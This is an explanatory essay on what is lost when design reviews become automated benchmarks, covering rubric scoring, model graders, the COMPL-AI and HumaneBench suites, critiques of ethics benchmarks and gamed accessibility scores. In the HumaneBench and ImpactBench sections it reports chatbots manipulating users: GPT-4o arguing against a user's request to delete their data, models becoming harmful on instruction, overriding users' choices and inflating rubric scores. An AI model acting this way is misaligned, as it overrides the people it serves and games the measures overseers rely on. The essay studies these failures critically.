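# What gets lost when qualitative design reviews become automated AI benchmarks

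## How a review question becomes a score

In a design review, people examine a product or plan in a structured way, discuss open questions and give reasons for a verdict. Space agencies hold design reviews before a mission moves from planning to construction, standards bodies hold them for new features of the web, and AI developers can hold them on the ethics of a product. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Much recent work on AI evaluation turns questions once left to reviews into benchmarks. Someone rewrites the question as a list of items, software or a language model checks whether each item holds, and a formula sums the results into one number. A few choices in this process, most of which look like technicalities, determine whether that number still measures what the reviewers were asking about.

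### What a review produces

NASA, for example, has a board of independent experts examine a space project at set milestones and advise senior managers on whether it should continue. According to NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), the board rates the project green, yellow or red on six criteria, including technical approach, management and budget, and writes a rationale for each rating. Every member also writes an individual report. A member who thinks the project is neglecting a concern can file a request for action, which stays open until that member accepts the project's written answer. The board then recommends a pass, a pass with qualifications or a fail, and explains why. Anyone who still thinks a decision is seriously wrong can send a formal dissent to higher management.

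Besides a verdict, the review produces reasons, a record of who disagreed, and changes to the design. The standard also rises during a project. The handbook warns that a deficiency the board might accept early will probably be unacceptable later. Some findings apply beyond the project that prompted them. In the minutes of one discussion, a participant recalled that the design review group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, wrote design principles based on recurring problems (W3C, 2024).

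A checklist is a list of items that someone marks as done or not done, present or absent. A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging quality, with or without points attached, and a grader judges each criterion separately. NASA's six criteria work as a deliberative rubric, which guides a discussion and requires written reasons but doesn't compute the verdict by formula. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rubrics that AI researchers use by how finely they divide a judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. A review can include checklists and rubrics, while a benchmark can run without a review meeting because its cases and scoring rule are fixed in advance.

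### Why people convert reviews

The obvious reason to automate a review is to save expert time. Dixit and Hosseini (2026) explain in *Are We Grading Properly?* that, in medical AI, physicians can write weighted criteria once and a model can then apply them at scale. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three AI research assistants on 65 questions, using 931 criteria and two language models as graders, which came to 5,586 separate judgments. Few organisations could ask a panel of specialists to make that many judgments for every new version of a product.

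Reviews are also slow. A NASA project hands over its first formal data package 60 days before the board's site review, and the briefing to senior managers may come a month after that review. The W3C minutes also mention feedback that its reviews take a long time. A board's verdict applies only to one project at one milestone, whereas a benchmark tests every system on the same cases, so the systems can be compared.

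Human reviewers may also be inconsistent or come under pressure. *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), from the NASA Office of Inspector General, includes a survey of people who had served on the boards. Of 23 chairs, 5 had felt pressure from NASA staff to change scores or recommendations, as had 12 of 109 members. Of 112 respondents, 31 said their regular duties left them too little time for the board. These numbers are small and self-reported, and the auditors acknowledged that the counts of people under pressure might not be significant, but they were still concerned. Using a scoring rule would prevent a project manager from pressuring reviewers to change a score, though the people who write the rule might still be pressured.

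There is experimental evidence that a rubric can reduce favouritism. In *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021), David Quinn describes asking 1,549 American teachers to rate a short piece of writing by a second-grader. The text was identical except for the name of the writer's brother, which was either Dashawn, to suggest a Black author, or Connor, to suggest a white one. On a vague scale from far below to far above grade level, about 35% of teachers put the "Connor" version at grade level or higher, against about 30% for the "Dashawn" version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. When the same teachers used a rubric that described each of its four levels, the gap almost disappeared, with about 37% giving each version one of the top two levels.

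That is decent evidence that specific criteria can remove bias, at least when teachers grade one short text by a child they have never met. But the rubric had fewer levels than the vague scale, teachers always used it second, and it covered only how well the child recounted an event. With the vague scale, teachers could also consider spelling, grammar or creativity, so some of the rubric's fairness may have come from judging fewer aspects of the writing.

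### Five steps from question to number

To turn review questions into a score, a team selects the questions, splits each into criteria, chooses who or what grades them, aggregates the results, and publishes the score or trains on it. Suppose a company is building an assistant that answers questions and manages a calendar, and its reviewers have been asking, "Does this assistant respect the user's attention?" The technology news site Built In describes a real benchmark, HumaneBench, whose aims include testing whether AI systems respect user attention.

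Selecting comes first, and it already narrows the question. Politecnico di Torino's *Digital Attention Heuristics*, a set of eight guidelines for interface designers, takes respect for attention to mean more than limiting screen time: technology should adapt to the user's goals, values and context. A reviewer can ask about all of that. The company, however, wants test cases made of single written exchanges, and a single exchange cannot show whether a week of notifications wears somebody down. The team keeps the part of the question that concerns answers and drops most of the rest. (Compliance test suites, which turn legal requirements into tests, involve the same kind of selection.)

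The team then splits what remains into criteria and assigns points to each. In one test case, a user asks when tomorrow's dentist appointment is. The assistant gives the time in its first sentence, adds a remark about traffic, and ends by offering to plan the rest of the week.

| Criterion | Points | Does the response meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer in the first sentence | +4 | Yes |
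| Stays under 60 words | +3 | Yes |
| Offers to switch off reminders | +3 | No |
| Ends with an unrequested suggestion to keep talking | −2 | Yes |
| Presses the user with false urgency | −4 | No |

The way the team divides its criteria can change a response's score considerably. A response that leads with the answer but runs to 80 words earns four points from the first two criteria, but would have earned none if the team had combined them into a single seven-point item. Dixit and Hosseini measured this effect on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. They split each criterion that bundled several requirements into equally weighted parts and had the same model grade the same responses again. Splitting "at least one of the following" items lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points on the conversations that contained them, because a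 response that satisfied one part no longer collected all the points. Splitting "all of the following" items raised scores by 18.9 percentage points on the conversations affected. Six AI models still ranked in the same order after every bundle was split, so the division matters less to a reader comparing models than to one deciding whether 70% is good enough. The experiment does not show which version is right, since "at least one of" may be exactly what the physicians meant.

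Software can count words, but deciding whether a suggestion was "unrequested" takes some judgment, so the company uses a model grader, a language model that decides whether a response meets each criterion. Autorubric, the open-source toolkit that Rao and Callison-Burch built for this purpose, sends each criterion to each grader in a separate request, so that a grader's judgment of one criterion is less likely to affect its judgment of another. With three graders and five criteria, each response needs fifteen requests, and a majority vote can decide whether it meets each criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model grader on 819 decisions about college chemistry answers, it agreed with human graders on 78.0% of them, and on 80.7% after it had seen five graded examples.

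Aggregation is the rule that turns many item results into one score. The basic formula is:

score = (points for criteria met − penalties) ÷ maximum positive points

The assistant's response earns 4 + 3 points and loses 2, out of a maximum of 10, so it scores 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. Scores below 0 are usually set to 0, and scores above 1 are set to 1. A response that met none of the positive criteria and triggered both penalties would therefore have its score raised from −0.6 to 0, the same score as an unhelpful response that wasn't manipulative. If a rubric contains only penalties, there is no positive maximum to divide by, so Autorubric starts from 1 and subtracts the share of penalty points incurred. With only the last two rows of the table, the assistant's response would score 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. The benchmark score is the average across all test cases.

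The company can now publish that score or use it to train the next version of the assistant. Training on rubrics has become common, and Chen and colleagues trace how rubrics went from a means of evaluating language models to a signal for training them. Both publishing and training give people a reason to raise the score. If the assistant adds an offer to switch off reminders to every answer and stays under 60 words, its dentist response goes from 0.5 to 0.8, but the user has one more irrelevant sentence to read.

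Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. This can happen without anyone cheating. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many developers try to improve their results on a popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit that task.

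### Reliability, construct validity and coverage

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent assessments give the same result. In the comparison of research assistants, the two model graders agreed on 78.5% of criterion decisions, a kappa of 0.53, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Both graders ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under only one grader. Dixit and Hosseini found closer agreement between model graders in their medical tests, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.88, so we can't assume that model grading has a fixed level of reliability.

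Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. Suppose the company drops its five criteria and scores respect for the user's attention by word count alone, with shorter answers scoring higher. The score would be perfectly reliable, because software returns the same count every time, but nearly worthless as a measure of respect for attention. An assistant could get top marks by giving the time of the appointment and leaving out that the dentist has moved, and the user would need several more messages, or a wasted trip, to find out.

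Coverage is the share of the faults an expert would object to that the criteria can detect. If reviewers reading the assistant's conversations objected to ten distinct faults, and the criteria could detect four of them, coverage would be 40%. A high score would not show whether the other six were present. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) makes this point about medical benchmarks, where a good rubric score does not show that clinically important errors are absent. Broadly worded criteria can catch more, according to the same paper, but they depend more on the grader's knowledge and make grading noisier. Some of the literature uses "coverage" differently. In ResearcherBench, the benchmark behind the comparison of research assistants, the "coverage score" is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. A response can score 100% on that measure even if the rubric misses half of its faults.

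Benchmark builders often leave validity unexamined. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, even counting those whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

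These percentages are approximate. Two experts coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.52, so turning judgments about validity into codebook items had its own reliability problems. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 17.1% of its benchmarks used a model as a grader, so it mostly describes an older style of test with exact answers. Open-ended qualities are probably no easier to validate, though. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, covering concepts with many possible meanings or no clear one. Bean and colleagues say this problem is common in benchmarks for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and give "harmlessness" as an example. Respect for the user's attention is surely another.

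## Which ethical principles survive translation into tests

Seven principles of European AI policy have existed as guidance, as questions for developers, as part of a law and as benchmark scores, so a reader can trace where each one changed. An expert group set up by the European Commission published them in 2019 in its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The principles are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

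In 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a questionnaire for developers, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Under human agency, a team considers whether users might rely on the system too much or grow attached to it, and whether someone can safely stop it. Under accountability, it considers whether to set up an ethics review board to discuss unclear cases. Like some fairness checklists, ALTAI is useful mainly for starting a discussion, since a bare "yes" means little. Its weaknesses are that developers assess their own systems and that their answers are a poor basis for comparing two products.

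The EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats the seven principles in recital 27, part of its non-binding preamble. The Act's binding articles turn parts of them into duties, but many of those duties are still broad. Recital 27 itself calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability", and judges have to decide what "appropriate" requires in a particular case. A benchmark has to settle that in advance because its scoring rule is fixed.

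### COMPL-AI, principle by principle

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act into technical requirements for language models and matched them to mostly existing benchmarks. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama. They tested each model without the product around it, which explains much of what was lost.

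| Principle | Measured fairly directly | Replaced by a proxy | Dropped or not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Stability when prompts change; resistance to hostile prompts | Nothing | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Nothing | Privacy and copyright, by what a model can recite | Quality of training data |
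| Transparency | Admitting to being an AI; watermarks; performance on standard tests | Interpretability, by calibration | Explainability; telling people their rights |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Some biases and unequal treatment | Nothing | Diverse participation; equal access |
| Social and environmental well-being | Toxic output | Social impact, by toxic output | Long-term effects on society; energy use |
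| Accountability | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |

Human agency and oversight, the first principle on the list, produced no tests. Guldimann and colleagues reason that it sets informal requirements for society and for whole systems, so it imposes no technical requirement on the underlying model. That is fair for a stop button, which is part of the product. It is less convincing for personal autonomy, which recital 27 also mentions under this principle, because a model's replies can flatter users, pressure them or discourage them from leaving. COMPL-AI does include part of the Act's article on human oversight under transparency, namely the requirement that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly.

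The suite leaves out accountability for a different reason, which is that Recital 27 lists it without defining it. It is hard to see what a test of a model could have measured anyway, since accountability is about which people are responsible for a system when something goes wrong. ALTAI's questions suit it better because an organisation answers them.

Corrigibility comes from an article of the Act on when regulators should classify further systems as high-risk. One factor is whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome that the system helped to produce. Guldimann and colleagues did not measure corrigibility because it has no clear technical definition or benchmark and depends heavily on the rest of the system. In AI safety, by contrast, the word usually means that a system does not resist correction. If a bank clerk can reinstate a loan application that a model rejected, the outcome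 is corrigible in the Act's sense, even if the model itself resists correction.

They also declined to score explainability. A language model can produce an explanation for its answer on request, but these explanations are not reliable enough to count as explainability, and no rigorous tool measures how well anyone can explain a model's output.

With interpretability, a closely related requirement, they used a proxy instead. The Act requires that companies deploying a high-risk system can interpret its output. COMPL-AI measures expected calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group and weight each gap by the group's share of the answers:

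calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 45 of those right, or 75%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, or 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. COMPL-AI applies this measure to the model's own assessment of its answers to trivia questions and to the probabilities it assigns to the options in a multiple-choice test.

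An overseer can make better use of a model whose confidence is realistic, but calibration doesn't show how the model reached an answer. A loan officer who learns that the model is 80% sure about a refusal still doesn't know whether the refusal rested on the applicant's income or their postcode. Even perfect calibration may not help a user tell good answers from bad ones. A model that is 70% confident in every answer, and right 70% of the time, has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 out of 1 for "interpretability" on the basis of its calibration. The gap under explainability is at least visible, whereas a reader who sees 0.98 may well conclude that somebody understands how the model works.

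The privacy results are weaker still. Guldimann and colleagues had no access to most of the models' training data, so they checked whether the models could reproduce passages from particular copyrighted books or supply particular people's personal details. No model failed the privacy test, and all scored at least 0.98 on copyright. The researchers call these benchmarks largely ineffective because they can detect only memorization of the books and details that someone thought to check. The scores for the whole principle, 0.99 or 1.00 for every model, are therefore best treated as inconclusive.

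Under recital 27, social and environmental well-being includes sustainable development and monitoring of long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy. COMPL-AI includes a form for calculating a model's energy use and carbon footprint, but the model's developers would have to supply the data. Only toxic output was scored, so for all 12 models the score for the whole principle is identical to the score for harmful and toxic content, between 0.96 and 0.99. Avoiding toxic output is desirable in a chatbot, but it has little to do with carbon emissions or elections.

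The fairness principle in Recital 27 says developers should include diverse actors and promote equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, while avoiding discrimination and unfair bias. Only the part about avoiding discrimination and bias became tests. One checks whether a model's judgment of somebody's income depends on their sex, and another whether its recommendations change with a user's protected characteristics. These tests are narrow, but they showed differences that a general capability test could not have. Fairness scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.63, and Llama 2-70B, an older and weaker model, scored 0.63 while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.50.

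The requirements that translated best already described a behaviour. Under the Act, people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. COMPL-AI tests each model on 74 scenarios, some of them misleading, in which the model should deny being human. Three models passed every time, while Yi-34B Chat passed in only 36% of cases. The test does not quite match the Act, since a product could meet the duty with a label on the screen. The Act also requires developers to mark synthetic text so that software can detect it. None of the 12 models came with a watermark, so all of them scored zero, a result that is hard to dispute. Similarly, to test robustness, researchers misspell or reword a question and check whether the model still gets it right.

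GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score of the 12 models, 0.84, but Guldimann and colleagues say they can't convert scores into statements about compliance until official standards exist. They concluded that no popular model complied with the Act, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about their training methods and data. Anyone could have established that by reading the documentation, without running a benchmark. These results are from the 2024 version of the suite, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. The suite is open source, so others can add tests where good ones exist, but testing only the model won't show whether a company is accountable.

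### Measuring respect for people one response at a time

HumaneBench tests much of what COMPL-AI left out under the principle of human agency. Its developer, Building Humane Technology, starts from eight principles: respect users' attention, give them meaningful choices, enhance their abilities, protect their dignity and safety, foster healthy relationships, prioritise long-term well-being, be transparent and honest, and design for equity and inclusion. The scenarios include a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight and a person in a toxic relationship asking whether they are overreacting.

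The developers test each model with its ordinary behaviour, with instructions to prioritise the humane principles, and with instructions to disregard them. According to the news article *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*, people scored some responses by hand and three language models graded responses. The news outlet ForkLog reports that scores range from −1 to 1, so a harmful response scores lower than a useless one.

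*Can AI Be Humane?*, Building Humane Technology's event page for the results, reports tests of 14 models on 800 scenarios. Every model scored above 0.5 by default, and humane instructions improved scores by 17% on average. When told to disregard the principles, 71% of the models became actively harmful and only 3 of the 14 still followed them. (Press reports give slightly different figures, such as 4 of 15 models.) Nearly all the models did poorly on respect for attention.

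The 71% figure measures how models behave when someone instructs them to behave badly. This matters because a company that profits from engagement could write such an instruction. But according to Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, the developers meant the third condition to simulate how users might steer a model through their own words, for instance by expressing loneliness. A lonely user doesn't order a chatbot to ignore their well-being, and a model that refuses such an order might still be steered by the user's loneliness. The published results don't show that models that resist one also resist the other.

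A single response can reveal some harms. In one scenario that Rumage describes, a simulated user wanted to delete all the personal information they had shared with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's response was an argument for keeping the information because it made their conversations more personal, followed by a question about what worried the user.

Erika Anderson, who leads HumaneBench, argues that finding out whether a model fosters dependence requires methods that follow patterns over time, because people have long conversations with chatbots and build relationships with them. She makes this argument in *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, which describes an October 2025 workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on benchmarks for human flourishing. She says she is nevertheless building a single-turn benchmark because there is still value in seeing how well the major models support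 humane principles. That's a reasonable compromise for a small organisation, but two of the eight principles, on healthy relationships and long-term well-being, concern effects that a single-turn test is too short to show.

A later project from the same workshop used longer conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 metrics, each of which names one observable behaviour and marks it as beneficial or harmful. One language model plays a user who pursues a hidden goal over several turns, and another judges whether the behaviour occurred. The team ran 48,540 of these conversations with ten models. HumaneBench's developers contributed to ImpactBench, which lists their equity and inclusion principle among its benchmarks.

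The longer format caught failures that a single exchange would have missed. In one conversation, a model gave a balanced view of a job offer, then told the user to turn it down when they pressed for an answer. In another, a model asked a student for their own ideas but ended up writing the whole essay. In emotionally oriented conversations, models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time, which fits HumaneBench's finding about attention. However, the simulated users were applying pressure, so these rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use.

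Even here, nobody measured dependence itself, and a simulated user can't become dependent. The MIT team calls its metrics behavioural proxies. Passing a test of support for users' agency does not show that users become more autonomous. To find that out, researchers would have to follow real people for months.

### The argument that ethics has no right answers to test against

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that it is impossible to benchmark whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a model's outputs against. Many tasks have such answers, at least in principle. For example, a photograph either contains a zebra or doesn't. LaCroix and Luccioni think researchers are not entitled to assume that ethical questions also have correct answers.

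LaCroix and Luccioni first criticize the use of moral dilemmas as test items. In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a bridge in front of it. Certain forms of utilitarianism, which judge an action by its consequences, recommend saving the five in both cases. A follower of Kant would object at least to the push, because it uses a person merely as a means. Philosophers designed these cases to bring out such conflicts, so LaCroix and Luccioni consider it a mistake to treat either answer as correct.

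Researchers could instead ask the public, as the Moral Machine experiment did in a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. But the responses describe what people say they want, and that doesn't establish how a car should act. A test based on them would measure only how closely a car's choices match the average participant's.

The deeper objection comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that an ethics benchmark presupposes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion, and that its builders rarely notice or defend this assumption. Emotivists disagree with realists because they think moral claims express attitudes and can't be true or false, while error theorists think moral claims are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't say which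 view is right. To the objection that software can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist, they reply that this is possible because the pictures exist and people agree about what a unicorn looks like.

That reply concedes a lot, because if agreement is enough for unicorns, it should be enough for any moral question on which people agree, whether or not moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni partly accept this. They say it may be possible to benchmark social conventions, but researchers would then have to say whose conventions they mean and stop calling the result ethics. They would prefer that people talk about values, since it is natural to ask whose values are meant.

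They also argue that ethics benchmarks would fail even if realism were true, because no dataset can cover the world's endless rare situations. But a benchmark can be informative without covering them all, just as a driving test is informative even though the examiner sees a learner handle only a few of the situations that can arise on a road. It can't, however, guarantee good behaviour in the cases it leaves out. Building Humane Technology hopes to offer a "Humane AI" certificate that consumers could look for, and a buyer could easily take that as a promise about situations nobody tested. The organisation has been more careful about whose values the benchmark reflects. Andalib Samandari, who co-developed HumaneBench, told Rumage that the principles are the team's own view of what "humane" means and that other cultures might want something else.

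### What went wrong in the ETHICS dataset

ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues first released in 2020, is probably the most-cited dataset for testing language models' grasp of morality, and it shows how a theory can change when it is turned into test items. It has separate sections for utilitarianism, deontology (which bases morality on duties) and virtue ethics (which bases it on good character). Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that the sections don't test those theories. The utilitarianism items require a model to judge which of two scenarios is more pleasant, but only one version of utilitarianism holds that pleasure is all that matters. The deontology items test whether a model can apply rules, but some utilitarians also want people to follow rules, because of the consequences. No item tests how a rule is justified, which is where the theories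 differ.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, also relabelled 100 randomly chosen items from each of the three sections. They disagreed with the original labels, which came from paid online workers, on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They found that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items couldn't be answered properly without more context. A model could get 18% of the deontology items right using only facts about what is physically impossible. For instance, it could reject the invented excuse "I don't need to feed the cat, because it lives on sunlight" without applying any principle about what people owe their pets.

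The last finding is the most damaging, because those items don't test ethical reasoning under any theory. The 19% is harder to interpret, partly because with only 100 items the true rate could be from about 12% to 28%. More importantly, the question was which scenario is more pleasant, and it isn't clear that philosophers are better judges of that than anyone else.

### Does a narrow test need a theory of ethics?

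A team could accept most of these criticisms, give up on measuring whether a model is ethical, and still count how often it claims to be human. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves note that different moral theories often recommend the same action for different reasons. A utilitarian might object to the results of the deception and a Kantian to the deception itself, but both can use the test. The argument that ethics cannot be benchmarked therefore undermines scores labeled "ethics" but does little to undermine a narrow measure of a specific harm.

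Narrowing the claim in the same way would answer part of the criticism of ETHICS. If ETHICS had claimed only to test whether a model can predict which events people find pleasant, the disputes within utilitarianism wouldn't matter, and it would be sensible to ask online workers. The items with missing context would still be bad.

But even when a team defines a harm precisely, experts may disagree about when it has occurred. ImpactBench's metrics are narrow and describe observable behaviours, yet when outside experts rated conversations for 18 of them, agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 across metrics, on a scale interpreted like kappa. Context probably explains some of this disagreement. Anderson gives the example of a chatbot that offers validation, which may help someone who is grieving but harm someone with anxious misperceptions about their relationships. Similarly, some users will find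 the calendar assistant's unrequested offer to plan the rest of the week considerate and others will find it a nuisance, so a rater who marks it as harmful is favouring the second group's view.

Someone also has to choose which harms to measure, and a narrow test can't guide that choice. In COMPL-AI, toxic language became the only measure of social and environmental well-being because a benchmark for it existed and the models could run it, though no moral theory ranks rude text above damage to democracy. A collection of narrow tests will tend to cover whatever is easy to test unless someone argues for a different selection.

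The defence of narrow tests also depends on reporting each result under the test's own name. Anybody can understand and check the claim that "Yi-34B Chat admitted to being an AI in 36% of scenarios". COMPL-AI also gives the model a transparency score of 0.46, which averages that result with its performance on knowledge and coding tests, its calibration and a zero for having no watermark. A user who wants to know whether the chatbot will pass itself off as a person needs the 36% figure.

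## What software can and cannot see in an accessibility audit

For years, people and software have checked websites against the same accessibility standard, W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), so researchers can count what each finds. WCAG consists of testable requirements called success criteria. One requires that people can operate everything on a page with a keyboard. Version 2.1 has 50 criteria at levels A and AA combined. According to the charity AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026), a page that fails one criterion doesn't conform to the current version, however well it does on the rest.

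### What an auditor does

W3C also publishes an evaluation method, which *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) describes in five steps. The auditor defines the scope, explores the site, picks a representative sample of pages, audits them and reports the findings. Picking the sample already takes judgment. According to *ScreenAudit* (2025), experts who audit mobile apps choose screens that cover the app's main purpose and the usual ways people move through it.

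On each page, the auditor reads the code and then tries to use the page as disabled people would. They use the Tab key instead of a mouse to move between links, buttons and form fields, checking that they can see where they are, that the order makes sense and that they can get out of every menu they enter. They also listen to the page through a screen reader, software that reads its contents aloud. Screen readers behave differently in different browsers, so testing with one isn't enough. For his own website's *Accessibility Statement* (2026), the web developer Manuel Matuzović tested four page templates with two automated tools, the keyboard, browser zoom, a Windows mode that forces high-contrast colours, and seven combinations of screen reader and browser.

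Even an audit like that can miss problems. Earlier research cited by Mishra and colleagues found that blind users run into problems the guidelines don't cover. A thorough evaluation therefore also includes disabled people trying to do what they came to the site for.

### What a rule checks

An automated rule selects elements of a page and tests whether each one meets a condition. The rule for images, for example, checks whether every image has a text alternative, the description that a screen reader reads aloud. Software can apply this rule consistently to a million pages.

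But the success criterion requires the text to serve the same purpose as the image, and that depends on why the image is there. If a photograph shows a red front door at the top of two steps, the description should mention the steps on a hotel's page about access and name the shade of red on a paint company's page. The rule would accept either description, or "picture.png", on either page.

An empty image description is even harder to judge. It is correct for a decorative image, because it lets a screen reader skip the image, but wrong for a chart. Mishra and colleagues give an example from the landing page of the textbook publisher OpenStax, where automated rules found nothing wrong with the images. A language-model agent then used a screenshot and the surrounding text to classify some images with empty descriptions as informative. An expert audit had also reported that the page failed the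 image criterion, though not necessarily because of the same images.

### How Lighthouse computes its score

Lighthouse is a free testing tool built into Google's Chrome browser. For accessibility it uses rules from axe-core, a checking engine from the accessibility company Deque. Each scored check, which Lighthouse calls an audit, has a weight of 3, 7 or 10 that reflects how badly a failure affects users, according to Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse accessibility score*. The *Lighthouse Accessibility Audit Guide* from Unlighthouse gives the formula:

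score = 100 × (total weight of audits passed ÷ total weight of audits that apply to the page)

Suppose eight audits apply to a page and it fails one of them:

| Audit | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images have text alternatives | 10 | Fail |
| Buttons have names | 10 | Pass |
| Form fields have labels | 10 | Pass |
| The page has a title | 7 | Pass |
| The page declares its language | 7 | Pass |
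| Links have names | 7 | Pass |
| Text contrasts with its background | 7 | Pass |
| Headings are in order | 3 | Pass |

The score is 100 × 51 ÷ 61, or about 84. Audits give no partial credit, so the page gets 84 whether one of its forty images lacks a description or all forty do. If the developer describes every image as "image", the score rises to 100. Deleting the images also raises it to 100, because the audit no longer applies.

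### A perfect score for an unusable page

In 2019 Matuzović tested how inaccessible a page could be and still score 100, and described the result in *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*. He started with a plain, accessible page with a heading, a link, some text and a small form, then added barriers for one group of users after another.

| Who could no longer use the page | What he changed | Why it passed |
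|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader users | Hid the whole page from assistive technology | Lighthouse didn't flag this at first |
| Keyboard users | Removed the outline that marks the selected element, then cancelled every key press | Removing the outline is fine if a designer replaces it, and the audits press no keys |
| Mouse users | Made the pointer invisible and disabled clicking | The audits click on nothing |
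| People who need high contrast | Gave text the same colour as the background, but only in high-contrast mode | The test ran in ordinary colours |
| Everybody else | Faded the page to 3% opacity | Lighthouse didn't flag this at first |

The page still scored 100 after he shrank the text to one pixel, so that Safari's simplified reading view would also fail, and encoded the words in the source code so that nobody could read them there.

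Google's tool later caught two of these tricks. According to a talk about the experiment, transcribed by Conffab, the score fell to 95 because the hidden content included links and fields that could still be reached by keyboard, and later to 94 because the text was too faint. Matuzović restored the score to 100 both times, first by making the links and fields unreachable by keyboard, then by fading the text with a different styling command that the contrast rule ignored. He also ran the page through axe, which flagged only that users couldn't skip repeated content, so he added a skip link that led nowhere. WAVE, another checker, reported the link as broken. He made the link point to itself, and the page then passed all three tools.

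Nobody builds a page like this by accident, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a high score is misleading. It does show that fixing the rules one at a time won't make a perfect score a guarantee of accessibility, because each rule detects particular code and a developer can usually create the same barrier with different code. Some of the tricks are also ordinary mistakes. Matuzović admits he has removed the focus outline in real work, and suspects that most of the developers in his audience had also excluded keyboard users at some point. He uses Lighthouse almost every day and says his complaint is about people who stop testing when they see a score of 100.

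Several of the barriers went undetected only because the audits didn't include operating the page, which software can do. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that presses keys at random and tests whether the page's responses follow formal rules for how it should behave over time. On 31 generated websites modelled on real ones, the checker reported 309 navigation failures, of which 274 were real.

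### How much the tools find

In 2017 the UK's Government Digital Service built a web page with 143 deliberate accessibility failures in 19 categories and ran ten automated tools on it. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* reports that all ten tools missed the same 42 failures, or 29%. Together, the tools found the other 71%, but the best single tool found 37%, counting errors and warnings, and Google's found 17%. In the April 2018 update, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, 13 tools found between 13% and 40% of 142 barriers. One reached 50% if its requests for a human to check something were also counted.

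Specialists who commented on the 2017 article criticized its test page. Wilco Fiers, who was helping to lead a W3C group on testing standards, said nobody designs tools for such an unrealistic page. Steve Green thought the page made the tools look too good because it had no date pickers, carousels or custom-built form controls. He said these cause most of the serious failures his team sees and that tools handle them badly.

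A later test by the consultancy Equal Entry supports Green's point that the choice of faults matters a great deal. In *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility*, six scanners found only 3.8% to 10.6% of 104 planted defects. The scanner that found the most defects raised two false alarms, while the one that found the fewest raised 474. This test therefore didn't show the trade-off Fiers had warned about, that a tool can usually find more defects only by raising more false alarms.

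Tests with planted faults don't show how common each kind of fault is on real websites. Deque (2021), which sells accessibility testing software, tried to measure this with data from more than 2,000 audits of real sites, covering over 13,000 pages and nearly 300,000 issues. It announced that its software had identified 57% of the issues, far above the usual estimate of 20–30%. But according to the company's *Accessibility Coverage Report*, in the same data its software found issues under only 16 of the 50 success criteria, or 32%.

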